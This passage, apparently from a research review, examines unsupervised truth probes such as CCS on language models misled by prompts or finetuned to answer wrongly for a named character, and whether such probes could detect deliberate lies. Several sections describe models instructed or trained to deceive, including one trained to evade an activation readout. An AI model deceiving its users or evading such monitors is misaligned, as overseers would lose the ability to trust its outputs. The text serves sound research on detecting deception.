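Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this feature. Alice's opinion is random, so about half of the versions ending in "positive" match it and half don't. Their average falls between the matching and non-matching versions, so subtracting it leaves the difference between the two groups intact. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe might detect only whether the same word appears twice, not anything about Alice's beliefs.

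Adding a meaningless word to the prompts can have a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues ended half of their prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", using the same word for both members of a pair. On film reviews with Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes identified the sentiment no better than chance. The top principal component and k-means mostly sorted the questions by the added word, and many CCS probes sorted them by that word perfectly.

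This is more surprising, because neither proposed answer matches a banana. A linear probe can separate the questions this way only if the network already combines the added word with the proposed answer. "Positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed" would lie on one side, and the other two combinations on the other. Varma told Filan that he was not sure what computation produced this, but suggested that networks often entangle features in unexpected ways and that subtracting the averages cannot remove the result.

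### An opinion the probe must infer

In a subtler experiment, Farquhar and colleagues showed the model three examples of Alice choosing the topic of a text, but did not include her answer to the test question. In the misleading version, she answered correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, with the explanation that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies, and the rest covered thirteen other topics.

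This setup is close to a prompt with false demonstrations, except that the falsehood applies to only one topic. A probe that follows Alice instead of the truth should be wrong only about companies. The researchers set the probe's sign using the other topics, so a reversal on companies would show up as low accuracy there.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, and the others predicted the true topic. The probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They did well on the other topics, so training had not failed for those that followed Alice. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss might select a truthful one, but the theorems give no reason to expect it.

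The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate on companies, as did CCS on the instruction-tuned T5. On the original T5, the probes seemed to detect mainly whether a text was about a company, both with and without the misleading examples. Only one method on one model therefore provides clear evidence that a probe can follow an inferred opinion.

It is also unclear what should count as true in this experiment. Each contrast pair ended with a sentence reporting which choice Alice makes. If Alice always avoids "company", the version in which she picks the wrong topic is an accurate report of her behaviour. Probes that followed her answers may have been tracking the truth of the whole sentence, as a truth probe arguably should, rather than her opinion about the text.

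### The wording of an ordinary prompt

The wording of a prompt can change what a probe finds even when the prompt has no misleading character. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a simple prompt, the unsupervised probes did poorly on Chinchilla. They were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the instruction was addressed to a fictional professor. The top principal component and k-means improved most. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the instruction-tuned T5, and accuracy on the original T5 stayed mostly near chance.

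Farquhar and colleagues argued that a probe for a model's knowledge should not depend on such an instruction. That is a little too strong, since the instruction may lead the network to assess the answers more carefully, which would improve a good probe's results too. But the dependence is still a practical problem, because the researchers needed the right answers to know which prompt was better. Someone who uses an unsupervised probe because they have no labels would have to guess.

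### A professor's answer to a maths problem

Canavan and colleagues ran a more realistic version of the opinion test on Llama 3.1 8B, using maths problems. Here the character who agrees with one of the two solutions at random is a professor. The user mentions the professor's answer but admits to being unsure. The prompt then gives both solutions and claims that the first is more correct than the second.

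The professor's answer harmed most methods much more than changing the punctuation or tense of one solution did. Canavan and colleagues think the difference reflects how prominent each feature is to the model. This fits the theory well, since all three features satisfy the CCS loss equally and differ only in prominence.

They also tested whether extra information or combining many probes would help. The easy labels in the table below come from statements comparing the sizes of two numbers.

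| Method | Data used for training | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled easy statements | Trains a supervised probe on the easy statements and applies it to the maths problems |
| CCS with easy labels | Labelled easy statements and unlabelled problems | Minimises a weighted sum of the supervised loss and the CCS loss |
| Consensus ensemble | Unlabelled problems | Adds the scores of 128 or 256 probes, reversing any that disagrees with the others so far on most questions |
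| Ensemble weighted by easy labels | Labelled easy statements, with probes that may come from unlabelled problems | Gives more weight to probes that rank the easy statements correctly |

The ensembles use either random probes or the leading principal components, in the hope that at least one component tracks the truth even if the top one tracks the professor. These methods sometimes did better than the standard ones, but none reliably solved the problem.

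The theory suggests why easy labels may not be enough. A probe that contradicts the labels on number comparisons has a higher loss, which rules out many of the features that CCS alone allows. But the easy statements do not mention a professor, so a probe could combine a direction for truth with a direction for agreement with the professor. The second direction would have little effect on the loss for the easy statements, but it could decide the answer to a maths problem. A consensus of probes could fail for a different reason. If many of the probes respond to the professor, they will agree about the professor's answer.

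Another approach, cluster normalisation, sorts the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and subtracts a separate average for each group. If one group contained all the problems where the professor favoured the first solution, every "true" version in it would agree with the professor, and the subtraction would remove that agreement. Canavan and colleagues found that the method did not appreciably improve CCS or the top principal component on these prompts. One possible reason is that the groups did not correspond to the professor's answers.

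This effect can occur even without an added opinion in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues also used political statements from a fact-checking website, where a statement's accuracy was uncorrelated with its political leaning. They asked explicitly whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method gave answers that matched the political leaning better than the facts. The only exceptions were ensembles of principal components, and these did not show the same advantage in a test on online comments, where most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt was about sexual content.

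Such features can be hard to notice in real data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), describes a test in which the methods had to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. The unsupervised methods did poorly even when the two kinds were equally common. The researchers attribute this partly to prominent features such as text length.

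### Why the 2022 prefix was an easy case

Burns and colleagues used the same absurd questions and answers every time, and these did not suggest an answer to any test question. In the theorem's terms, the prefix supplied no feature h that changed from question to question and that a probe could follow instead of the truth.

The table compares it with the later tests. "Competing answer" means an answer that the prompt states, requests or implies for the particular question.

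| Test | Competing answer | How often it is right | In the fitting data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd prefix, UnifiedQA | None | – | Apparently | CCS 84% accurate |
| Request for the incorrect answer, UnifiedQA | The wrong option | Never | No | CCS 80% accurate |
| Mention of the wrong answer, DeBERTa | The wrong option | Never | No | CCS below 31% |
| Alice's stated opinion, Chinchilla | A random option | Half the time | Yes | CCS follows Alice |
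| Alice the anti-capitalist, Chinchilla | The wrong option for companies only | Half the time | Yes | Almost half of CCS probes follow Alice |
| Professor's answer, Llama 3.1 8B | A random option | Half the time | Yes | Most methods lose over 10 points |

An unsupervised probe does not always follow a competing answer, as the 80% result on UnifiedQA shows. But that probe was trained on clean prompts, where the requested wrong answer was not a separate feature it could learn. In the last three tests, the probe could learn either the correct answer or the competing one from its training data.

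With the 2022 prefix, the one alternative to the truth that a probe could follow was the answer UnifiedQA would go on to give. This alternative was weak, since it matched the truth on 71% of questions. It may also have been hard to find in the encoder, because the model scores its answers later, in the decoder. On the decoder, CCS was barely more accurate than the model itself, as expected if it partly tracked the model's upcoming answer. A general loss of information in the decoder could have the same effect.

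## Models finetuned to answer wrongly when a name appears

A misleading prompt may not mislead the model, and when it does, the experimenter seldom knows what rule the wrong answers follow. Finetuning gives the experimenter more control over whether and how the model errs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) finetuned "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". Each model can evidently work out many of the right answers, since it gives them for Alice. Because the errors for Bob follow a fixed rule, the experimenter can check whether a probe's output matches the truth or the rule.

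Mallen and colleagues built twelve datasets for this purpose. Five cover arithmetic, and the other seven cover subjects such as the locations and populations of cities, school science, authors and the sentiment of a text. The models include Mistral 7B, which has the decoder-only design that the tests of 2022 and 2023 mostly did not include.

### Addition with a wrong first digit

In the addition dataset, Bob adds the numbers correctly and then raises the first digit of the result by one. The correct sum of 23 and 45 is 68, so Bob's answer is 78. The model receives a proposed sum and classifies it as right or wrong. The table shows how it should classify three such statements.

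| Statement | With "Alice" in the prompt | With "Bob" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = 68 | True | False |
| 23 + 45 = 78 | False | True |
| 23 + 45 = 69 | False | False |

CCS uses a contrast pair, made by attaching each of the two possible judgements to the statement. For "23 + 45 = 78", the judgement "false" is correct whichever name the prompt contains. A probe that follows the truth should therefore give "false" in both cases, while one that follows the model's output should change its answer when the name changes.

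The third statement matters because Alice and Bob agree about it. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the three kinds of statement and the model follows Bob's rule perfectly, scoring the statements Bob accepts as 1 and the rest as 0. A true statement then ranks below a false one that Bob accepts and ties with a false one that Bob rejects, so the AUROC of the model's answers against the truth is 0.25. The AUROC would be higher in a dataset where Bob's rule often gives the right answer, even though the model followed the rule just as closely.

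Arithmetic may also be a favourable case for a probe, because the network may need to compute the right answer to produce the wrong one, as GPT-J perhaps did with false examples. The most direct way to produce the wrong answer 78 is to compute the right answer, 68, and then change the first digit. If the rule for wrong answers ignored the truth, the network would not need to compute the right answer first.

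### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

In one comparison, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In a harder one, they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This resembles the situation of someone who can check a model's answers to simple questions, and finds them truthful, but wants to know the truth about difficult questions that the model might not answer truthfully.

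A supervised probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either whether a statement is true or which answer the model should give, because the two labels are identical on every training example. Mallen and colleagues recognised this ambiguity, and Jayabahu later derived an exact consequence of it. On questions where Bob's answer is the opposite of the truth, a probe that ranks a true statement above a false one has ranked them correctly for truth and incorrectly for Bob's answers. Its AUROC against the truth and its AUROC against Bob's answers therefore add up to one, so a probe that scores 0.8 against the truth scores 0.2 against Bob's answers. This doesn't predict which label a given probe will follow, but one test on such questions is enough to find out.

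The choice of layer also affects the result, because a probe close to the output is more likely to pick up the answer the model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest informative layer. They measured each layer's AUROC on the same kind of questions as the training data, subtracted 0.5 for guessing, and took the first layer that reached at least 95% of the best layer's value. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.40 better than guessing, the rule selects the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88.

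This rule needs no information about Bob's questions, so someone could use it without knowing where the model is untruthful. But it compares AUROCs, so it needs true and false labels for some training questions. A CCS probe whose layer is chosen this way therefore depends partly on labels, although they don't determine its direction.

### Performance gap recovered

An AUROC of 0.75 on Bob's hard questions would be impressive if the model could barely answer them and disappointing if it knew nearly all the answers. To take account of this, Mallen and colleagues reported the performance gap recovered:

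performance gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of the model's untruthful output on Bob's hard questions, and the ceiling is the AUROC of its truthful output on Alice's hard questions. Both use the true answers as labels. A probe recovers 0% of the gap if its AUROC equals the floor, 100% if it equals the ceiling, and a negative percentage if it is below the floor.

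The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, a gap of 0.34. The table gives the results on Bob's hard questions. The figures in the last column are calculated using these averages, not reported. For example, 0.53 + 0.54 × 0.34 is about 0.71.

| Method | Fitting data | Gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
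| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | All the data | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | All the data | 15% | 0.58 |

The supervised probe in the table, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, was the best method Mallen and colleagues tried. It recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts on questions no harder than those it was trained on, so the harder questions seem to explain part of the gap it didn't recover in the table.

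When trained on Alice's easy questions, both unsupervised methods recovered just over half the gap. This is better evidence than the 2022 experiment with absurd questions and answers, because the finetuned models were following a known false rule and the tests covered twelve kinds of question.

The floor of 0.53 also means that Bob's answers, averaged over the datasets, had almost no relation to the truth. By contrast, when UnifiedQA was asked for the incorrect answer, reversing its answers would have made most of them right. A probe that copied Bob's answers would have an average AUROC not much above 0.5 with either sign, unless the experimenter chose the sign separately for each dataset.

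### Fitting on all the data

The 54% figures come from probes fitted on Alice's easy questions, which requires knowing which prompts make the model truthful and which questions are easy. An unsupervised probe is meant for cases where nobody knows this, so the natural procedure is to fit it on all the prompts, including those where the model's output is false. When fitted this way, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap, and its AUROC of about 0.58 was closer to chance than to the ceiling.

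The principal-component method fell less, from 54% to 36%. The two methods had done equally well on Alice's easy questions, so there was no sign in those results that mixed data would affect CCS so much more.

The fall to 15% looks more like the result of a probe finding a poor direction than of a probe finding Bob's answers. Bob's answers may provide another yes-or-no feature that satisfies the CCS loss, much like a character's stated opinion, but probes that had adopted this feature should have followed the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues found that the two unsupervised methods rarely switched to doing so. The scores in the table could not establish this, because a probe that copied the output perfectly would recover 0% of the gap, and so would a probe that had found nothing useful and happened to have an AUROC of 0.53.

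The mixed data could produce a poor direction for at least two reasons. The hard questions include some that the model can't answer even for Alice, so their contrast pairs carry less information about the truth. The name also varies from prompt to prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can find a direction that tracks even a meaningless word added to half the prompts. Fitting the probes on all of Alice's questions, and separately on the easy questions of both characters, would show how much of the drop in performance comes from difficulty and how much from including Bob's prompts.

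Mixed data has the opposite effect on supervised probes. When Jayabahu instructed Gemma-2-9B to tell allies its secret bit (a value of 0 or 1) and to deceive rivals, the model gave about 80% of the rivals a false answer. At the final layer, a supervised probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.015 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly everything backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, always labeled with the true bit, had an AUROC of 1.000. The result was similar for models rewarded for deceiving the rival.

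The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the two probes using equal numbers of examples. But more conversations with allies could not have trained the probe to choose between the truth and the expected reply when they differ. Labelled conversations with rivals provide that training, but an unsupervised probe has no such labels.

Neither training on easy labelled questions nor training without labels had become dependable by 2026, as the tests by Canavan and colleagues showed.

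### Middle layers and late layers

Probes on the middle layers of the quirky models usually gave the right answer regardless of the model's output, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. This agrees with the results for GPT-J, where late attention heads copied the false labels of earlier examples. It also helps explain why Mallen and colleagues preferred an early layer to the most accurate one. On Alice's questions, a late probe that predicts the model's output looks as accurate as one that tracks the truth, and the two differ only when the name changes to Bob.

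The reversed probe on Gemma-2-9B followed the same pattern. In every model where Jayabahu plotted such a reversal layer by layer, the probe trained only on conversations with allies reached an AUROC of 1.000 at an earlier layer and began to rank the rivals' conversations backwards only at later layers.

A probe on an early layer can work only if the network has already found the answer by that layer. In Jayabahu's main task, where the prompt stated the secret bit, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation read it perfectly by layer 4 in one model. When Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the equivalent probe did no better than guessing through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. The sum of 23 and 45 also has to be worked out, because the question doesn't state it. A probe on a quirky model therefore has to read the activations after the network has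 worked out the answer but before the process that produces Bob's answer takes over, and the same layer may not suit every dataset.

### Varied wording

The unsupervised results depended heavily on uniform wording. When Mallen and colleagues varied the phrasing of the questions, the unsupervised methods recovered almost none of the gap. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered −1% of it, which means it did very slightly worse than the model's own untruthful output.

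A likely explanation is that subtracting the averages removes only the effect that the answer word has equally on every prompt. If some prompts end in "true" and others in "yes", or if the answer follows different kinds of sentence, that effect varies, and the subtraction leaves large differences that depend on the wording. Some of these differences have opposite signs in the two members of a pair, as the truth does, so CCS can detect them instead of the truth.

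Ending every prompt with the same standard question partly restored the results. This fits the explanation, since the activations then come after identical text. Because the recovery was only partial, differences earlier in the prompt must still have affected the probes. The remedy is easy for anyone who controls the prompts. It is less helpful for checking what a model wrote in an ordinary conversation, where appending a question might change what the model represents.

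A supervised probe has an advantage here. If a difference in phrasing is unrelated to the truth across labelled examples in several wordings, training gives that difference little weight. CCS doesn't use labels, so its training has no comparable way to discount the difference.

### When Bob's wrong answer is a correct report

Some of the prompts ask what Bob thinks rather than what the right answer is. If a prompt asks whether Bob would accept the statement "23 + 45 = 78", "true" is the correct reply. The model has accurately reported a fact it learned about a fictional person, and the reply counts as false only because the scoring uses the rules of arithmetic.

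The request for the incorrect answer raised the same problem, since a probe that correctly judged the completed text as a whole would be marked wrong. The supervised result of 75% therefore shows that a linear probe can often recover the arithmetic truth while the model writes something else, but not that the model represents its own reply as false. Separate results for prompts that ask what Bob thinks and prompts that only mention his name would help, although the finetuned model might respond to the name alone as if asked what Bob thinks.

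A different concern is that finetuning may have been too light to disturb what the models knew. Mallen and colleagues finetuned with low-rank adapters, which leave each original weight matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Such a small change might leave the model's existing computation intact and add a small component that alters the answer when it detects "Bob". In that case, a probe in the middle layers would succeed because the finetuning had hardly affected them, and its success would be little evidence of how probes perform on a model that learned its falsehoods during its original training.

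The course of training is consistent with this. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) finetuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on modified versions of the datasets, and often saw the models learn to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob. But training only a small number of weights doesn't guarantee a small effect on probes. Jayabahu also used low-rank adapters for his reward-trained models, and the probes trained on truthful conversations still reversed in several of them.

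Full finetuning, which updates every weight, would test whether the results depend on using adapters. If probes recovered much less of the gap after full finetuning, much of the recovery with adapters would be due to the weights they leave unchanged. A similar recovery would rule out the adapter as the explanation, but a more basic limitation would remain. Half of the training rewards correct answers, so the model must keep its knowledge of addition to answer for Alice, however many weights can change. Training a model to be wrong about a subject in every context would not require it to keep its knowledge of that subject.

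### Datasets with almost no gap

In two of the twelve datasets, the model's output was almost as accurate for Bob as for Alice, so a probe had little to recover. Such small gaps make the measure very sensitive to noise. If the floor is 0.80, the ceiling is 0.82 and a probe's AUROC is 0.79, the formula gives −50%, although the probe is only 0.01 below the floor. With the average gap of 0.34, the same shortfall would give about −3%.

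This affects the averages only slightly if one averages the AUROCs before applying the formula. If one applies the formula to each dataset and then averages, the two datasets could change the result a great deal, and the AUROCs obtained above from the average floor and ceiling would be less exact. The comparison between the two kinds of fitting data is more reliable than any single percentage, because both use the same test questions, floor and ceiling.

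A gap can be small because the model doesn't know the answers even for Alice, because Bob's rule is usually right, or because the model never learned to treat the names differently. Johnston and colleagues found that Mistral 7B did not learn the quirk on the modular addition or authors datasets, and that Llama 3.1 8B did not learn it on authors, school science or the hemispheres of cities. Researchers therefore need to check whether a model learned the quirk on each dataset.

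### Anomaly detection and the names

Later work on quirky models has concentrated instead on using activations to flag prompts on which a model behaves unusually. The detector is trained on activations from trusted prompts, here Alice's easy questions, and gives a high score to activations that differ from them. Mallen and colleagues reported that such a detector could identify untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

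A detector could reach that figure by detecting that the name "Alice" is missing. To make this harder, Johnston and colleagues used sixteen names for characters who answer correctly and sixteen for characters who follow the wrong rule, and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted prompts. With Mistral 7B and a standard detector, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many datasets. The table gives AUROCs for some of the datasets, averaged over many detectors.

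| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic with both models but much less consistently on the other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had barely learned to answer differently depending on the character in the inference questions, which could explain the low detection score there. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment questions, but the detectors still did little better than guessing on those.

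The detectors did about as well on questions where the wrong rule gives the right answer as on questions where it gives a wrong one. With Mistral 7B, one detector had an AUROC of 0.84 when the two kinds of character agreed and 0.81 when they disagreed. It must have been responding to the kind of character in the prompt, or to the rule the model was applying, rather than to whether a particular answer was false. That could be a useful warning, but a truth probe is meant to supply the right answer, which this detector doesn't do.

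Johnston and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of character using the score of a supervised probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral 7B, the probe averaged 0.64 across datasets. It scored below 0.5 on addition, perhaps because a wrong first digit in a sum has little in common with a popular misconception.

Their datasets had another flaw that matters for unsupervised probes. In the school science questions, more than 99% of the easy examples had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". CCS and the principal-component method depend on truth varying among the examples. Suppose that being correct moves the yes version's activations by +1 along some direction and being incorrect moves them by −1. If a share π of the yes versions is correct, the variance along that direction is

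4 × π × (1 − π)

This equals 1 when half of them are correct, but only about 0.04 when 99% are. Subtracting the average removes nearly all of the shared component, so almost any other difference between the prompts could be more prominent than truth. An experimenter has to know the answers to balance the training data, and Canavan and colleagues list balanced data among the conveniences that may have made earlier evaluations too optimistic.

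## How a misled model differs from a model that lies

A quirky model accepts 78 as the sum of 23 and 45 because the prompt contains the name "Bob". Its training did not reward it for getting anyone to believe that answer. A probe that gives the right sum has recovered the truth from a model that answers wrongly, but many people who want such a probe also hope it would expose a lie. Whether it would do so depends on what a lie involves and how lying would change the activations.

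### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. An actor who announces on stage that he is dying is not lying, because he doesn't intend the audience to believe him. Some philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive, according to the philosophy article *Lying and Deception*.

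Under this definition, a lie can be true. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is lying if they name Canberra to mislead a tourist. A lie detector therefore has to compare a model's output with what the model believes, but experimenters have mostly scored probes against the right answers. The two standards agree only when the model's belief is correct.

People can also deceive without lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available language models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A probe could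 correctly classify every such statement as true or false and still miss the deception.

Applying the definition to a language model requires evidence of a belief and an intention, so researchers often substitute things they can observe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This test uses the model's answers in other contexts as a proxy for its belief and the instruction as a proxy for its intention. By this standard, a model can lie to the person who told it to, even though that person is not deceived.

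Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, concentrate on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from camouflage, such as the shape of a stick insect, and from reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to conclude, and she would have no reason to bluff against someone who had seen her cards. So one can test for strategic deception by changing what the listener knows and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. A quirky model would presumably still accept 78 if the prompt added that Bob had already checked the sum on a calculator. Smith and colleagues say that a similar model, finetuned to answer wrongly for users with a certain name, is probably showing conditioned behaviour.

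### Five ways to produce a wrong answer

The table compares the situations that researchers have tested with deception for a goal.

| What the model does | Does it work out the truth? | Does the wrong answer depend on that? | Is the aim to deceive a listener? | Does training favour activations that are hard to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses accuracy because of odd text | Possibly | No | No | No |
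| Imitates false examples | Often | Yes, if the false labels depend on the true ones | No | No |
| Gives the wrong answer on request | Usually | Yes, when there are two options | No, the user asked for it | No |
| Errs on a cue after finetuning | If the rule requires it | Probably for Bob's sums, but not for a rule that ignores the truth | Not evidently | Not if training rewards only the answers |
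| Deceives for a goal | Usually | Usually | Yes | Possibly, if training penalises lies that a probe detects |

A truth probe can identify a false output without detecting an intention to deceive. If the network represents the right answer and the probe reads it, its reading will differ from the false output whether the cause was a confusing preamble or a plan to deceive. The intention matters only if it changes the activations, for example by adding features that the probe could pick up instead of the truth.

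Lying does not by itself make activations harder to read. When training rewards a model only for convincing text, any activations that produce the text receive the same reward. But if developers penalise the model whenever a probe detects a lie, training can reduce the penalty either by making the model honest or by altering its activations so that the probe stops working. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade a readout of its activations, so such evasion is possible. Burns's companion essay excludes this case by assuming that the model does not actively try to obscure its representations.

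### From a misled model to a lying one

To conclude from these experiments that a probe would expose a lie, one has to accept three premises:

1. When a prompt misleads the model, the probe does not merely copy the model's output.
2. What the probe reads instead is the model's belief.
3. The probe would still read that belief if the model were lying.

The evidence that a probe does more than copy the model's answers is strongest when UnifiedQA was asked for the incorrect answer, because CCS stayed accurate while most of the model's answers were wrong. The evidence is much weaker for UnifiedQA's decoder, where a misleading prefix lowered CCS's accuracy almost as much as the model's.

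A probe that doesn't copy the output may still have found something other than the truth. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on LLaMA 30b, a decoder-only model with 60 layers. Their contrast pairs were plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements in each group were true.

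| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average probability, plain statements | Average probability, negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The losses are far below 0.25, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.5. But in layers 56 and 60, the probes had mostly learned to recognise negation. Subtracting each group's average should have made this difficult for a linear probe, because both groups then have the same average along every direction. These probes, though, had a hidden layer of 100 units, which could pick up other differences between the groups. The result is therefore better evidence that a low loss doesn't imply truth than it is of how well the usual linear version works.

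Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency cannot separate truth from related properties, such as being both true and commonly believed. This example is weak because when the truth is not commonly believed, neither member of a contrast pair has the property, so a probe for it would give zero to both and have a consistency loss of 1. A better example is the property "most people believe this", which gives a consistency loss of 0 whenever a majority takes one side, even if the majority is wrong.

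### Whether the probe reads a belief

An accurate probe may use information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and are based entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions. Likewise, a probe could turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

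To rule this out, Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it to perform its task, and the pattern can be mistaken. Researchers can test whether the model uses the pattern by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. The misleading-prompt experiments of 2022 and 2023 read activations without changing them, and later experiments that did change them gave mixed results. For example, when Davide and Collovà removed their probe's direction from Minerva's later layers, this corrected none of the model's wrong answers.

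In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each one to some degree. CCS on UnifiedQA does well on accuracy. It also transfers from one dataset to another, which is some evidence of uniformity (the same representation working across subjects). It does less well on coherence, because Roger found that CCS probes often classified both members of an unfamiliar contrast pair as true, or both as false.

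CCS also can't measure how strongly a model believes something. A probe that gives 0.6 to one member of a pair and 0.4 to the other has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, while a probe that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the extremes even when the model is uncertain. As a result, a confident disagreement between probe and output could mean that the model guessed wrongly rather than lied.

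Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, because the models only predict which words come next. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies, and a model may likewise need to track the truth to predict text well. They don't claim that models must track the truth, since truth is not always useful for a task, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

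Smith and colleagues use a different standard, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behaviour. A model could then believe something without having any representation that a probe could easily read, so a probe's failure would not show that the belief is absent. This standard is hard to apply to language models because people normally infer beliefs from actions together with desires, and researchers are unsure what desires, if any, to attribute to a model. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other action to show which statement it believed.

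Another possibility is that the probe reads what people generally believe. Burns guessed in his companion essay that the truth-like features in the models of 2022 might correspond very roughly to what a human would say is true, and to nothing more. A probe that read such a feature would still mark "cats are mammals" as true when the model denied it. It would not help if the model lied about something that only it had worked out, such as whether its own code contained a hidden flaw. People would most need a probe to detect lies of this second kind.

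### Why a liar might be easier to read

Burns and colleagues said they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie or deceive, because they knew of no suitable way to do so. They proposed lie detection as a stress test for future work and thought CCS might need changes, such as a better way to ensure that it recovers the truth rather than what the model says.

They did think the approach might work. Their example was an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. The agent might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect from its messages but still represent internally whether it is lying. CCS also uses no human judgements, so a model that has learned to fool human evaluators would not necessarily fool CCS.

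A lying model may also actively evaluate whether a text is true, as CCS requires, when a confused model does not. To avoid the truth consistently, a model has to know what the truth is. On a balanced set of two-option questions, a model with no information about the answers will be wrong about half the time. Being wrong 90% of the time takes as much information as being right 90% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 10% of simple statements right when told to be deceptive, so it must have distinguished most of the true ones from the false ones. If a distracting text reduces another model's accuracy to 50%, the right answers may be missing from its activations.

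This advantage is smaller for open questions. A model asked for the capital of Australia can name almost any city and be wrong, so it needn't work out the answer. It can also repeat a false denial it learned in training without assessing the facts each time. Even when a model must work out the truth in order to lie, it may do so at one point in the text and no longer represent the truth where the probe reads the activations.

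### What else a liar might represent

A model that deceives for a goal may have to represent the truth as well as whom it is deceiving, what that person already believes and which answer it plans to give. The planned answer is especially likely to mislead an unsupervised probe because, like a character's opinion, it satisfies the CCS loss just as well as the truth does.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions, tells the truth about 70 and lies about 30. A probe that tracks the truth scores 100%, while one that tracks the answer the model plans to give scores 70% and is wrong on all 30 lies. That 70% is close to the average accuracy of CCS on ordinary prompts in 2022, so a probe can have respectable overall accuracy and still be useless as a lie detector. Experimenters therefore have to report accuracy on the lies separately, with the probe's sign fixed beforehand.

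If a model lied about every question, a probe for the truth and a probe for the model's planned answers would differ only in sign. If it lied only occasionally, a probe could in principle separate the two, but the lies would also be harder to notice without labels.

The activations may also differ from one kind of lie to another. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector can generalise only if the cases share something internal. A feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever made them, would help. But similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without representing that tactic, because it searches for each move separately. Smith and colleagues expect reflex-like deception to rely on mechanisms specific to each case, so a probe that works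 on a quirky model might miss a strategic lie, or the reverse.

### The shortage of clear examples

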